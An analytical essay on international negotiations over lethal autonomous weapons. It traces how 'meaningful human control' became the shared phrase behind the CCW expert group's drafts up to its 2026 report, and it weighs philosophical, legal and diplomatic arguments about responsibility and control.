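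Requiring a person to approve each strike seems to close the responsibility gap, because somebody has again made the decision, but Sparrow expected this remedy to work only in the short to medium term. He thought combat would become too fast for human decisions, enemies would jam the link to the operator, and once one country did without supervision, others would have a strong incentive to follow. He also saw a difficulty when a person does make the final decision. If a fighter pilot fires at an icon that software has wrongly labelled hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. Sparrow's argument therefore gives little support to requiring approval alone and more to Article 36's demand for information.

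Philosophers still start from Sparrow's paper, which Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the classic statement, but they also dispute it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), published in the same journal, argues that Sparrow relies on an incoherent idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions yet bears no responsibility for them. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a fair reply. Children choose for themselves, so their commanders do not fully control them, but they are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison shows that something can fall between a tool and a responsible agent, but not that any weapon does. The Harpy, for instance, has no ends of its own, and Sparrow accepts that the weapons of his day resemble long-range artillery, for which the officer who fires is responsible.

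The premise about the officer is the weakest. Officers can answer for using a weapon whose effects they can anticipate, or for releasing one they did not understand. The GGE on LAWS took a similar line in its draft of December 2025, which would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Sparrow could rightly reply that blaming an officer for recklessness is different from blaming somebody for killing soldiers who had surrendered. There would also still be cases in which careful people use a well-tested weapon and it does something terrible. Whether those cases justify a ban depends on how common they are. Galliott and Forge debate whether the responsibility gap can justify a ban, and the argument against is that people stretch the conditions for responsibility too far.

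The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that somebody must know enough about a weapon, and have enough authority over it, to answer for what it does. Having a person watch each strike is one way to arrange this, but strict limits on area, time and targets might work as well. The argument supports responsibility more directly than it supports control, and a government that objects to the word "control" can accept nearly all of it.

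### Other ways to define the problem

In 2013 the British government defined the problem as compliance with existing law. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, said that international humanitarian law was enough to regulate these weapons and that Britain had no plans to call for a ban. Under this definition, each government reviews its own weapons and no new rule is needed. The campaign group Article 36 pointed out that Britain did not publish its reviews, so outsiders could not tell what level of human involvement a weapon needed to pass. Part of the British position has since become common ground. On 31 August 2026 Ukraine's delegate told the GGE that judgement and control are not absolute and serve compliance with the law, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

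Engineers may see the problem as one of reliability. The British doctrine note treated it this way when it discussed software testing and certification, and it predicted that the necessary AI would arrive in less than 15 years, or by 2026. Missy Cummings, an engineer whose work Williams discusses in an article on the idea of the "meaningful human", doubts that control is meaningful when operators decide under severe time pressure, and proposes "meaningful human certification" during development instead. The case for certification is strong for a gun that shoots down missiles, since engineers can count hits and misses. It is much weaker for judgments of proportionality, because lawyers disagree about the right answer and testers therefore have no firm standard for scoring the machine.

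Others worry most about arms racing. Their problem would remain even if every weapon worked perfectly and a person approved every shot, because two rivals could still build more and faster weapons out of fear of each other. The remedy is a limit that binds both. A national promise to keep control binds only the country that makes it, so if Sparrow is right that unsupervised weapons will beat supervised ones, a government that keeps its promise alone will be at a disadvantage in battle.

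China has proposed the narrowest definition. Its 2022 working paper, which UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) includes, separates unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. The unacceptable kind has five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
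- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what people expected.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, hardly any existing weapon qualifies. The Harpy does not, since it attacks only radars and does not learn. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already be unlawful, and few commanders would want one they could not stop. China could therefore support a ban on the unacceptable kind and give up very little. The proposal could also be a good-faith attempt to begin with the cases nobody will defend, but it would leave almost every current dispute outside the ban. Bode et al. (2023) compare Chinese, Russian and US practices and statements on these weapons and acknowledge that the differences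 make agreement difficult in a forum that works by consensus.

### Who has a problem under paragraph 25

The definition of an autonomous weapon affects which governments have to justify weapons they already own. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3* describes a split in the 2017 talks between participants who wanted to discuss only future weapons and those who wanted to include existing ones. Sari (2026) reports in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Phalanx, an American naval gun that finds, tracks and fires at incoming threats without an operator's input, entered service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have adopted it. Under a broad definition, all of these states already own autonomous weapons and have to justify them, which China's definition does not require.

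The GGE settled on a working characterisation of autonomous weapons in paragraph 25 of its September 2026 report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). It describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Once in use, the combination can find a target, choose it and attack it "in a way that results in loss of life", with no operator stepping in.

Delegations had argued for months over the wording that now reads "operating together". The chair's June draft used the phrase "functionally integrated" to describe components. Mexico's delegate valued the phrase because it showed that the parts of a weapon need not share one physical body. Russia's delegate also wanted it, but in a different place. The American delegate said that the phrase did not work, and wanted to make clear that the whole system, not each component, identifies and engages targets. According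 to the United Nations transcript, the chair replaced it on the afternoon of 31 August with "that operate together", which he said meant the same and was harder to misunderstand.

Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. His EJIL: Talk! article gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two may well operate together. In a network, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, so nobody can list the parts of the weapon in advance. The word "capable" also brings in parts that could contribute but do not, so a government might have to review a sensor or a data program as if it were a weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The campaigning organisation takes its name from this provision. Sari treats the breadth as a consequence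 that the drafters may not have intended, rather than as a flaw. His reading is literal, and governments that want a narrower scope can cite the chair's explanation against it.

The drafters were also divided over the wording that excludes weapons whose targets people have already determined. The text before them on 31 August read "the specific target or specific group of targets". Pakistan's delegate noted that armies often identify groups by their characteristics. If "all hostile radars in this valley" is a specific group, then a Harpy sent to find them would not count as an autonomous weapon, and almost no other weapon would either. The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to pick out each object. The chair refused, because the word "group" would then add nothing. To deal with weapons that lie dormant long after somebody has set their targets, he suggested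 that the exclusion also require people to determine the moment of engagement. The Harpy would then count as an autonomous weapon, because its crew does not know when a radar will start transmitting.

Delegates had a similar dispute over lethality. Russia's delegate wanted the definition to mention death because the group's mandate covers lethal weapons, not systems that only damage infrastructure. Panama's delegate asked what would happen in the case of a civilian who loses a limb but survives. The adopted wording mentions death, as Russia wanted, but it describes what a weapon is capable of, so a weapon that has so far destroyed only equipment may still be covered if it could kill. On this reading, the definition could cover some of the air defences and systems protecting vehicles from incoming fire that Czechia's delegate had warned against including.

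The rolling text's definition excludes decision-support systems, even those that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has observed. Australia's delegate said that the definition was also not meant to include systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon. But if Sari is right about "operating together", the same program could fall outside the definition when it advises an officer and inside it when it supplies information directly to a weapon. An army could then avoid the definition by having an officer approve each of the program's suggestions, however little time the officer has to check them.

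### Whether the question is too narrow

In *Locating LAWS*, Williams (2021) objects to the whole debate, whichever phrase its participants prefer. He argues that any definition of meaningful control assumes a view of what a human being is, and that the debate assumes a rational, rights-holding individual of a Western and masculine type. The people most likely to live under autonomous weapons, in poor and insecure places where many have already experienced armed drones, have little say in what control is for. Williams does not claim that the talks are neocolonial, which he treats as a separate question. He wants researchers to work with and learn from these communities, but he does not predict what the researchers would find.

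Statements at the 2026 talks partly answer Williams's complaint. Algeria, speaking for the African parties to the convention, called human judgement and control fundamental, and Pakistan, Sierra Leone and Palestine joined a Brazilian statement that placed special importance on them. These governments were not repeating a Western demand against their own interests, and Pakistan's delegate argued for a wider definition than several European delegates did. But a foreign ministry may not share the views of villagers who live under drones, and Williams's complaint is about whose knowledge counts, which a list of signatories cannot settle. A more serious problem is that he gives no example of a rule that would change, so a drafter who agreed with him entirely would not know what to write differently.

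Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, would extend control to the democratic decisions by which a country goes to war. An operator may understand a weapon perfectly and approve each strike in a campaign that the public never had a chance to refuse. Suchman has also distinguished a weapon's accuracy in hitting its target from a military's accuracy in deciding who is an enemy. Control over the weapon helps it hit the target, but may not protect people whom an intelligence analyst has wrongly put on a target list.

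Still, there are good reasons to keep the question narrow. The law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, regardless of who started the war or how each side decided to enter it. If limits on weapons depended on a democratic mandate, soldiers' duties towards civilians would depend on their country's constitution, and each side would have an excuse to deny the other's right to fight. A narrow rule is also easier to apply. An inspector or a military lawyer can ask how long a weapon may search and who can switch it off, but has no comparable test for whether a people has truly consented to a war.

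Widening the question to how governments decide to go to war would also fail in Geneva, because it would give Türkiye and Russia an easy reason to refuse the rest. On 31 August, Türkiye's delegate objected even to extending one paragraph from international humanitarian law to international law in general. Russia's delegate warned that its consent to the rules for the session would lapse if non-governmental participants politicised the work or accused states of anything.

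Parliaments are a better place for Suchman's demand, which can be pursued there without a treaty. In 2012 an MP asked the British government whether it would report to Parliament before deploying autonomous weapons. Ministers replied that Britain had no such weapons, and they did not commit to reporting.

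## Aligning interests behind one phrase

A narrow question also suits people who disagree about almost everything else. Between 2014 and 2016, campaigners who wanted a ban, lawyers who wanted armies to follow existing law, officers who wanted reliable weapons, and governments that make weapons could all say that people must stay in control. Callon would call this an alignment of interests.

### Why each party could want control

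Campaigners wanted a treaty. A call for human control, which British ministers had already promised, was harder to dismiss than a call for a ban on killer robots, and it also held the campaigners' coalition together. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that requiring meaningful human control would protect human dignity, help armies comply with humanitarian and human rights law, and make it easier to hold people to account. People who cared about only one of these benefits could support the requirement. However, a government can praise human control and still refuse a treaty.

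The ICRC wants armies to obey the law of war. Talking about control let it turn general rules into questions about what a particular commander knows about the weapon and its surroundings, and what that commander can still change after launch. If it had only repeated, as Britain did in 2013, that existing law covers every new weapon, each government would have decided alone what the law requires.

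Officers used the word "control" long before campaigners did, and they have their own reasons to want control. A weapon that strikes the wrong object wastes ammunition, may kill friendly troops and can expose its user to legal action. In 2007 the Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The air force did not need a phrase negotiated in Geneva to ask for a change, and the modified missile let a person pick the target with a laser.

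But officers also want speed, and a ship's crew cannot deliberate over every incoming missile. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) cites Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, who observed that many weapons already in service, which nobody objected to, would have failed one set of minimum standards for meaningful control proposed that May. Officers can therefore support control most easily if design, training and orders count towards it.

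Governments that produce weapons could have kept saying that existing law is enough. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), describes what three of them have made of control instead:

- Germany holds that people must make decisions over life and death, but that the level of control needed depends on the weapon and the situation.
- France would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. "Partially autonomous" weapons can meet the requirement through measures taken at any stage from programming to use.
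- Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons, by which it means weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement".

A government can side with the majority on these terms and keep its programmes. The British statement is almost true by definition, since the ministry that owns a weapon also judges what involvement is appropriate. The phrase also helps manufacturers get money, because the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a condition of funding. Mako names no programme that any of the three governments has given up for lack of control.

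Researchers wanted a problem they could make progress on. Asking what people must know and do was easier than defining autonomy, on which Britain and the United States were already far apart, and it attracted funding. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, developed the idea under a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI. The institute had also organised a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers used the phrase. Researchers and campaigners who repeated the phrase were therefore not always endorsing it independently of one another.

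### Papers, meetings and an adjective

Article 36 spread the phrase through short papers timed to diplomatic meetings. It wrote a memorandum for the CCW meeting of November 2013 and another, *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems*, for the first expert meeting, in May 2014. Delegates to the April 2016 expert meeting had at least four papers on human control to read, from Article 36, Roff and Moyes, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. UNIDIR thought the phrase gave governments and the public a common language, whatever their technical knowledge.

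Delegations at the expert meetings of 2014 to 2016 were not negotiating a text, so they could try out the phrase without committing their governments to anything. Smaller meetings took place around them, including one UNIDIR held on the phrase in May 2014, which Moyes and Robert Sparrow attended. The ICRC (2016) brought representatives of 20 states together with experts and campaigners at Versoix, near Geneva, a month before the 2016 expert meeting. These smaller meetings gave officials a reason to see their own problem in somebody else's terms, as Callon's researchers did with their graphs of falling scallop stocks.

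According to UNIDIR, many states at the first expert meeting welcomed the concept of human control as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed more study. Two years later, Human Rights Watch saw "emerging agreement" that it should be central to the talks. By then, many governments had accepted human control as a topic for discussion, but far fewer had agreed to make it a rule.

The word "meaningful" helped align interests because it sets a threshold for human control without specifying where it lies. Article 36 (2016) based the phrase "meaningful human control" on the premises that nearly everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to be substantial.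 In *Evaluating human control*, the organisation called the whole phrase a placeholder.

When critics called "meaningful" vague, Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until somebody listed what control consists of. It suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase "meaningful human control" because no state had proposed it. Article 36 still preferred "meaningful" because the word is broad, expresses a principle instead of a desired result, and suggests something human rather than administrative, and it objected that "appropriate" depends on context.

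The last objection was the most important, because control that only has to be appropriate can fall very low wherever circumstances favour relying on the machine. The United States argued in 2018 that less human involvement might be more appropriate for some defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx gun. That is reasonable for the Phalanx, but states could use the same word to justify less human involvement in weapons that search for targets over a city. The GGE's later phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", uses the kind of adjective that Article 36 had advised against.

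### Boundary objects and constructive ambiguity

The museum Star and Griesemer studied shows how one thing can serve people with different purposes. Amateur collectors in California used maps that marked trails, campsites and places to find specimens, while the biologists' maps showed abstract ecological zones. Both kinds of map had the same outline of the state, so a collector's specimen could go on a biologist's map although neither person used the other's categories. The outline was a boundary object, loosely filled in where the groups shared it and much more detailed in each group's own work.

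Campaigners, officers and defence ministries all accept that having no human control is unacceptable and that pressing a button is not enough. These shared premises let them discuss and compare proposals, even though they understand human control differently. Campaigners associate it with dignity and a treaty, officers with training and rules of engagement, and defence ministries with a review procedure.

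Constructive ambiguity is a diplomat's term for wording deliberately left open so that opposed parties can accept it. A boundary object need not be deliberate. The outline of California served as one for a museum, though it wasn't drawn for that purpose. A boundary object also has to support continuing work, whereas an ambiguous sentence may only help negotiators finish a meeting. "Meaningful human control" began as both. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) say openly that its details were left undecided to encourage agreement, and then propose details to discuss.

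Vague terms are common in the law of war. UNIDIR notes that treaties prohibit "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining either, and suggests that human control may not need a precise definition. The comparison is partly fair, but those terms have acquired some meaning from military manuals, court judgments and decades of argument about particular weapons. Human control would need a similar history, and much of the relevant practice is secret. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on its law and policy blog, says that the phrase gained broad support without agreement on what it meant, and that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how armies operate.

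### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

The two-tier approach gave a common structure to supporters of a ban and supporters of regulation, who might otherwise have spent the talks opposing each other. The first tier prohibits some autonomous weapons, and the second permits the others under conditions. Germany and France have promoted the approach since 2021. Minor (2023) reported in *Laws for LAWS* that a broad range of countries accepted it, including many that were developing such technology.

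A weapon's tier depends on whether people can exercise enough control over it. Governments ban weapons that people cannot control sufficiently and regulate how people control the rest. In its comments on the GGE's November 2024 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, Article 36 welcomed a matching pair of rules, one requiring control and the other prohibiting weapons without it.

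Campaigners and weapons producers can both accept this structure, with campaigners trying to enlarge the first tier and producers trying to keep it nearly empty. A ban on France's category of weapons completely outside human control and the chain of command would cover very little, as would one based on China's definition. By contrast, the ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) proposes a ban on targeting people directly, which would affect real military plans.

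In a CCW working paper (2025), 42 of the treaty's parties called the two-tier approach "widely supported" and the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. They included Austria, Brazil and Pakistan as well as France and Germany. The approach is now so familiar that *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) describes governments as having met since 2014 to ban some of these weapons and regulate others, although they had not yet agreed on that division in 2014.

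A first tier that bans only weapons that cannot comply with the law could be useful, despite the objection that it merely repeats the law. Governments would have to agree on which weapons these are, instead of each deciding alone in an unpublished review. That benefit depends on the text describing the banned weapons well enough for an outsider to recognise one.

### Thirty minutes over a valley

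A made-up mission illustrates the disagreement. An army sends a loitering weapon with one warhead to spend 30 minutes searching a valley of 20 square kilometres for mobile rocket launchers. Ten minutes before launch, a reconnaissance drone filmed two launchers there and no civilians. The weapon can send pictures to an operator by radio. Unless otherwise stated in the table, soldiers have closed the only road.

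People could judge the mission under four readings of control: somebody must approve each strike, be able to abort it, have set limits beforehand on target, area and time, or be able to anticipate and limit the effects.

| What happens | Approval of each strike | Power to abort | Limits set beforehand | Control over effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator studies a picture of a launcher in an empty field and approves the strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
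| The weapon announces its target, and the operator has 20 seconds to stop it but does not | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The enemy jams the radio, and the weapon hits a launcher in an empty field | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The enemy jams the radio, the road is open, and a bus is next to the launcher when the weapon strikes | No | No | Yes | No |
| The weapon drifts out of the valley, and the operator approves a strike on a launcher in an empty field there | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
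| The road is open, and the operator approves within a second, without noticing the bus next to the launcher | In form only | In form only | Yes | No |

All four readings permit the first strike. They would all rule out a weapon that roamed without limits, that nobody could stop, and whose effects nobody could foresee. They differ on the cases between these extremes, which include most of the weapons that armies want.

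The readings cannot be ranked simply from strict to lenient. In the last case, the approval requirement, which sounds strictest, is met on paper while people on a bus die. Only limits set beforehand rule out the strike outside the valley, though they look lenient in the jamming cases. Control over effects is the hardest to check from outside because it depends on what the commander had reason to expect. With the road open and the radio jammed, the commander would have lacked that control even if the bus had never come.

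Each reading has defenders. Human Rights Watch, which wants control over selecting and engaging each target, comes closest to the first. The Dutch government has defended the third, arguing that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. The GGE's phrase, which covers a weapon's "use and effects", leans towards the fourth. Supporters of a power to abort differ over who must hold it. Roff and Moyes, two of the phrase's main advocates, want a chance to intervene in time, but they allow "another system, process, or human" to do it, and they say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. No human can intervene within picoseconds, so they would sometimes leave the power to abort to a machine.

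The half-hour mission gives cars that the drone did not film more time to reach the valley. If the road is open and cars travel at 60 kilometres an hour, a car from up to 10 kilometres away could have arrived unseen by launch, ten minutes after the drone filmed the valley. By the end of the mission, that distance is 40 kilometres. If roads ran in every direction, the area from which a car could have come would be sixteen times as large. This is why Article 36 claims that a larger area and a longer search reduce control when the surroundings are equally complex. Article 36 accepts that a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. A newer version of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours, long enough for almost any observation made before launch to go out of date.

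Time limits have a precedent in the Hague Convention of 1907, which banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. But UNIDIR asks whether armies would simply reactivate a weapon each time its limit ran out. If an operator renewed the 30 minutes without looking at new pictures, the limit would still formally apply but have very little effect.

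A weapon with four warheads would divide people further. Roff and Moyes keep Article 36's demand for control over each attack and add that orders from higher commanders cannot replace a judgement made in the local fight. But they accept that nobody has settled how far apart the targets of one attack may be, or how long an attack may last. Striking four launchers scattered across the valley could count as one attack or four. They worry that armies will stretch the word "attack" until one decision covers a whole operation, so that the legal test weakens as the weapons improve. This is a good reason to doubt that existing law alone will keep people in control.

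### Three attempts to examine the phrase

One researcher, who observed GGE sessions in 2021 and 2022, has studied how the participants imagine human control. The method was critical discourse analysis, which examines how language supports or undermines political positions. The material was statements and papers from 34 states, organisations and other participants between 2017 and 2022. The researcher sorted them into supporters of a ban, moderates and sceptics, and found five main stories about control:

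- Technology will solve the problem (Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States).
- Humans are always in charge, so no new rule is necessary (Russia, Israel and India).
- Control is a moral duty that protects human dignity (Stop Killer Robots, the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of ten mostly southern states).
- People must remain the ones who decide on the use of force (Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand).
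- Control ensures compliance with the law (Germany, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and, less clearly, China).

Israel gave the plainest version of the second story in 2018: "Humans are always those who decide, and LAWS are decided upon." On that view, every weapon is under human control because somebody chose to use it, so the phrase cannot exclude any weapon. The researcher concludes that such stories make some weapons seem legitimate and others illegitimate, and so affect which rules seem possible.

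The sorting shows that similar words accompany very different policies. It is weaker evidence that the stories shape the policies, because a government may decide it wants a weapon first and choose its story afterwards. Although the phrase "meaningful human control" brought the sceptical states into the discussion, the study also found that they never adopted it as a concept, preferring terms such as "supervision", "involvement" and "judgement".

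A philosopher of AI has argued that each word in "meaningful human control" can be read in several ways. "Meaningful" may describe the human, so that only people with the right training and abilities qualify. It may also describe the control, or refer to whatever is meaningful in life and should be left to humans. "Human" may mean an operator, a designer, a government or the person affected, or a humanlike style of control that a machine could exercise. "Control" may be over a system's output, its training data or the situations in which people use it. On this analysis, the weapons debate is mostly about an operator's control over output, which is only one of many possible meanings.

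The exercise is more useful for finding gaps than for writing rules. In one of its examples, the architect Eyal Weizman lost his permission to travel to the United States after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The official handling his case had formal authority over the result but could not say why he had been flagged, and so lacked the information to question it. An officer reading a list of suggested targets may be in the same position. But a weapons treaty cannot give everyone control over everything meaningful in life, and delegates would be right to leave most of the other meanings out.

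In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022), a legal scholar in Amsterdam, instead looked for what the competing definitions share. He collected statements from 2013 to 2021 by states, organisations and academics about what meaningful control requires. He started from six categories in an earlier Swedish report and arrived at five elements, which he put in the order a commander would meet them.

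In the valley, the commander would first learn how the weapon works, what is in the valley and how the two might interact, for example if the enemy put out decoys (awareness). The commander would then decide whether to use this weapon at all, which Kwik calls weaponeering and regards as the strongest form of control. Finally, the commander would limit the targets, area and time (context control). Tighter limits can compensate for poor understanding. Together, awareness and limits make the outcome predictable and the commander accountable, because someone who understood the risks and sent the weapon anyway caused what followed, even if the machine picked the target.

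This is the most practical of the three studies. It offers a decent answer to much of Sparrow's responsibility gap, but not to cases in which careful people use a well-tested weapon. Kwik could not reconcile his sources on whether a person must keep a live link to the weapon. Some insist that people take part in real time, and others deny that the law requires it. He includes the link but marks it as disputed, so the framework gives no firm answer for cases in which the enemy jams the radio. He also gave every source equal weight, so an academic's suggestion counted as much as the position of a government that would have to sign a treaty. His five elements show what writers on the subject have in common, but governments may agree on less.

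### Does vagueness help the weapons it should restrain?

Critics say a vague phrase can make weapons seem acceptable without changing them. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned in 2015 that the phrase might become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". A ministry can point to a human somewhere in the process, call the weapon controlled and go on as before. Focusing on the moment of attack may also make other military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis software, look harmless by comparison.

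The usual reply, that no precise term would have gathered as much support, is probably true. A rule that a person must approve each strike would have prohibited the Phalanx, and the governments that use it would have rejected the rule at once. A rule requiring only that limits be set beforehand would have lost the support of many campaigners. Calls for an outright ban were clearer, but they interested fewer governments than human control did.

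But the reply justifies only starting with a vague phrase, not keeping it vague. Article 36 meant governments to define the phrase, and Kwik observes that they never really managed to. In March 2026, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, still listed the role of human judgement and control among the fundamental points on which the GGE was divided. The vagueness also failed to win over the sceptics, who had preferred other words from the start. It did keep campaigners, the ICRC and several European arms producers together long enough to agree on a two-tier structure.

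The criticism that the phrase "meaningful human control" lets governments describe what they already do as control is much better supported than the stronger criticism that it leads to weapons that would otherwise not exist. The stronger criticism lacks evidence, and the Phalanx entered service decades before anyone spoke of meaningful human control. Describing existing practice as control matters more as time passes, because a state that already has the weapons loses little while others argue over definitions.

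Drafters can use a broad phrase that everyone can accept as the general duty, then add limits under it that are specific enough for a violation to be clear. The GGE's November 2024 draft partly did this by mentioning limits on types of targets, duration, geographical scope and scale. But it did not say how strict those limits should be, so a commander could comply by limiting a weapon to 30 minutes over a valley or to nine hours over a province.

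## Negotiating the wording in Geneva, 2019 to 2026

The limits on targets, duration, area and scale in the November 2024 draft are almost the same as those the GGE accepted in May 2023, and some of the wording around them dates from 2019. Drafters who need consensus reuse old sentences because a government cannot easily object to words it has already accepted.

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. One requires people to keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The only principle not already agreed in 2018 concerns "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. Under this principle, governments should decide how much interaction a weapon needs by considering the setting in which they will use it and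 the complete system's characteristics and capabilities. The word "interaction" commits them to very little, because even switching a weapon on is a form of interaction. The principles mention a responsible chain of human command and control but do not otherwise refer to human control.

In its 2023 report, the group concluded that upholding international law requires "control" with regard to these weapons. The word "human" did not appear before "control", so the sentence left open who or what exercises it. Governments had already accepted wording that included "human" without "control". Over the three years after the report, the chair tried to get both words into one sentence.

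### The phrase, draft by draft

Robert in den Bosch proposed the rolling text for the group's second session of 2024. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, he credited the text with moving delegations from political positioning to legal, military and technological questions. The UN makes these transcripts with speech-recognition software, and they are not official records. This one renders his "control and human judgment" as "controlling human judgment".

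Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) quotes an early version of the phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". The draft used it in describing an autonomous weapon, and the description also covered weapons that need only nominal human input after activation. Article 36 welcomed this as a way to close a loophole, and treated the phrase as another name for meaningful human control. Digital Watch records that by 8 November the draft referred to human control and judgement. *Machines should not decide on life and death*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes a longer version, "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

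In 2025, the draft wording changed to put "judgement" before "control". The new order appears in a background paper by the chair, which Human Rights Watch (2025) discussed in May, and in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). A Reuters report in the Indian outlet ThePrint still quoted it in March 2026. The chair reversed the order again during the final session.

| Date | Wording for the human role | What changed |
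|---|---|---|
| 2019, guiding principles | "human-machine interaction" | |
| May 2023, GGE report | "control" | "Control" appears without "human" |
| 26 July 2024, rolling text | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | "Human" appears without "control" |
| 8 November 2024, rolling text | "human control and judgement" | "Control" replaces "involvement" |
| May 2025 to March 2026, rolling text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Judgement comes first |
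| July 2026, draft final report | "human judgement and control" | "Context-appropriate" drops out |
| 1 September 2026, chair's suggestions | "control and human judgement" | Control comes first, and "human" no longer precedes it |
| 4 September 2026, adopted report | "control and human judgement" | No further change |

On 1 September, China's delegate read out the July wording as the original formulation. By then, a separate paragraph dealt with context, using the factors from the 2019 principle almost word for word.

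The adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, keeps the order used in the chair's last draft. At the preparatory meeting, In den Bosch summarised the passage as a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The passage then specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, and sets out measures for doing so.

The paragraph numbers changed between drafts, so citations to them should include the draft's date. Human Rights Watch, commenting on the July draft, placed the measures under paragraph 36. They were in paragraph 38 in the chair's suggestions of 1 September and in paragraph 37 two days later. On 4 September, Türkiye's delegate cited one of them as 36(d). The sentence containing the phrase moved from paragraph 36 to 35 when the chair deleted an earlier paragraph.

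None of the phrases in the table includes "meaningful". Belgium's delegate reminded other delegates in September 2026 that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise for governments that had wanted meaningful human control. Campaigners noticed too, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### Whether control has to be direct

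In 2025 the chair put the main disagreement to delegations as a set of questions, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces. He asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target and, if not, whether the phrase meant that people can sometimes exercise control earlier, before the weapon begins to select a target. He also asked which features of the context should determine how much control people need, and when. Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegations were still debating the phrase's meaning that September.

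A year later, most delegations that addressed the first question said no. The ICRC's delegate told the session of 1 September 2026 that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct human control over the weapon itself. In the ICRC's view, users must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Bulgaria's delegate agreed. Norway, Pakistan and China wanted to keep a statement that people need not exercise constant direct control.

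Sri Lanka's delegate disagreed, calling the word "indirect" a critical legal loophole that would let programming before a mission replace supervision during it. But few delegations defended Sri Lanka's position in the final session. Governments that wanted strict rules had largely given up the idea that a person must watch or approve every strike.

### What turned on the order of the words

The United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September records a long argument about the chair's reversal of "judgement" and "control". The word "human" applies to both nouns in "human judgement and control", but only to "judgement" in "control and human judgement".

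Israel's delegate supported the change. He said the old phrase presented judgement and control as a single concept, which encouraged people to read it as "a form of ongoing human control" over the system. Israel wanted the wording to allow for judgement exercised through a weapon's design and operating limits, mission planning, and the decision to activate the weapon.

The British delegate gave a different reason. She said that states control their armed forces and the equipment those forces use, and that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls that keep an attack lawful. For Britain, the essential human contribution is judgement about the expected effects, and control is how an institution carries out that judgement. A software lock that stops a drone from leaving its assigned area would be a control in this sense, even though no person operates it during the flight.

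Pakistan's delegate replied that people also set such limits, and that only people could define the area, duration and target profile. If the text attached "human" only to judgement, the delegate argued, a reader might conclude that "a machine could control itself". Norway's delegate feared that the human role would shrink as people handed over more tasks, unless the text explicitly named human control. In a statement the same day, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged delegates to attach "human" to both judgement and control.

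Britain and Pakistan could both be right about the software lock, since a person sets the boundary and the machine enforces it. They would disagree in substance if the software could also move the boundary. Under the British wording, a well-tested rule for moving it might count as one of the institution's controls, while Pakistan would look for a person who had made the change.

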